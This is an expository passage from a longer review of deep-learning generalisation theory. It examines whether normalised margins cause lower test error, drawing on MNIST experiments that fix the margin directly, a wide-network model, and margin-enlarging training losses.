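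Mouton does not know why Task 5 differs from the other development tasks. It repeats Task 4 without batch normalisation, but τ drops from 0.67 to 0.23. The best result on Task 5 was only 0.40, with 270 components, whereas the other development tasks did best with two to five.

The method also relies on the directions of greatest variation being the ones that matter. Mouton gives a counterexample in which two classes lie at −1 and +1 on one coordinate and the other coordinates are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The first principal component runs along the noise, almost parallel to the boundary, so the constrained margin is very large even though every example is 1 unit from the boundary. The scores suggest that photographs rarely have this structure.

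### Setting the margin directly

A measure can correlate strongly with test error without affecting it. Farhang and colleagues tested for a causal effect by choosing the normalised margin themselves. Their recipe for a ReLU network without biases has three parts:

1. Rescale every input to the same length, which is 28 for an MNIST image of 28 × 28 pixels.
2. Train with a squared-error loss that is zero when the correct logit equals a target α and the others equal zero.
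3. After every step, rescale each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm.

If training reaches zero loss, every training example has a Frobenius-normalised margin of exactly α. The norms are fixed, so the raw margin is also α, and the inverse margin here ranks networks in the same order as a normalised measure would.

#### Large margins without generalisation

They first returned to the experiment in which Bartlett and colleagues had separated true from random labels. They trained five-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Without control of the weights, the network with true labels had the larger spectrally normalised margins, as in 2017. They then applied the recipe, with a target of 1 for the true labels and 100 for the random ones. The random-label network now had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, against 81% for the true-label network.

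This is consistent with the theorem, which only gives an upper limit on error. But the random-label network errs on 90% of new images, so any valid limit for it must be at least that high. The true-label network has smaller margins, so its limit must be higher still, although it errs on only 19%. The margin distributions of Bartlett and colleagues therefore do not give a general way to rank networks.

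In another experiment, Farhang and colleagues trained two networks on the same 500 MNIST images with the same target margin, but one also had to fit 1,000 more images with random labels. The two had nearly the same distribution of normalised margins on the 500 shared images, but test accuracy was 81% for the first network and 35% for the one that also fit random labels. A bound on test error that depends only on these margins and the Frobenius norms gives both networks the same limit, which must be at least 65% to hold for the second network.

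A third experiment used no wrong labels. They drew random weights until a network classified five MNIST images correctly, then trained a second network to reproduce its outputs on those images. They repeated this for 1,000 pairs at each width. At some widths the trained and sampled networks differed clearly in test accuracy, even though their margins and norms matched. How training finds a solution therefore affects test accuracy independently of margins and norms.

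Together these experiments rule out the strong claim that the normalised margin determines test error. Defenders of the claim can reply that the first two experiments rely on random labels, which nobody uses in practice, and that the third has only five training examples.

#### Where the margin did control test error

With true labels and ordinary training, by contrast, Farhang and colleagues found that larger normalised margins went with higher test accuracy. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images and changed the normalised margin in three ways: by varying the scale of the initial weights, by varying the target margin with free weights, or by using the full recipe. The relationship held in all three cases, and the three curves of accuracy against normalised margin nearly coincided.

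Varying only the initial scale would give weak evidence, because the scale also affects how much the network's features change during training. Banburski and colleagues had varied it in 100 convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images, and found that networks with a larger area under the curve of sorted margins tended to have lower test error. The agreement among the three curves makes it more likely that the margin is the cause, at least for small networks trained on small sets of digits.

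Farhang and colleagues explain both kinds of result with a model of very wide networks. Give such a network random weights of scale σ, and keep only the weights that produce outputs of ±γ on the training set. For a new input, the output then follows a normal distribution with

mean γ·C₁ and standard deviation σ^L·√C₂

where L is the number of layers. C₁ depends on the inputs and the training labels, and C₂ on the inputs alone. The ratio γ/σ^L acts as a normalised margin. When it is small, random variation swamps the mean prediction.

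Suppose C₁ = C₂ = 1. At a ratio of 0.5, a single network agrees with the mean prediction 69% of the time. At a ratio of 2 it agrees 98% of the time, so raising the ratio to 10 can add at most about 2 percentage points. With random labels the mean prediction is useless, and a large margin only makes the network agree with it more often, which accounts for the reversed ordering. The small gain at high ratios also suggests why margins might stop mattering in ordinary networks, if their normalised margins are already large enough.

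Averaging the outputs of m networks divides the standard deviation by √m, so under the model, 100 networks with a margin of 0.1 should do as well as one with a margin of 1. In networks trained to separate even from odd digits, averaging many small-margin networks matched the accuracy of a single large-margin one, and the curves closely resembled those of the model.

### Training for larger margins

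One way to test whether larger margins lower test error is to train for them. Elsayed and colleagues designed a loss function that pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples at any chosen set of layers. Mouton and colleagues report that it measurably enlarged the margins but did not significantly improve test accuracy. The loss also predicted generalisation poorly in the 2018 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, where a regression on its values at four layers predicted the generalisation gaps of held-out networks less accurately than the average gap would have, in all three families of networks.

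Other attempts to enlarge input margins have had conflicting results. Jiang and colleagues cite Sokolić and colleagues, who improved generalisation by maximising a different approximation to the input margin. Mouton and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training, which also enlarges input margins, lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

The result of Elsayed and colleagues is evidence against the practical claim that enlarging any margin improves a network, but weaker evidence against a causal role for margins in general. In the wide-network model, extra margin brings no benefit once the mean prediction dominates. The loss also enlarges distances in every direction, including the many that are irrelevant to real images. Constrained margins avoid that problem, but Mouton and colleagues only measured them. Training networks to have larger constrained margins would test whether the best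 margin-based predictor also causes lower test error.
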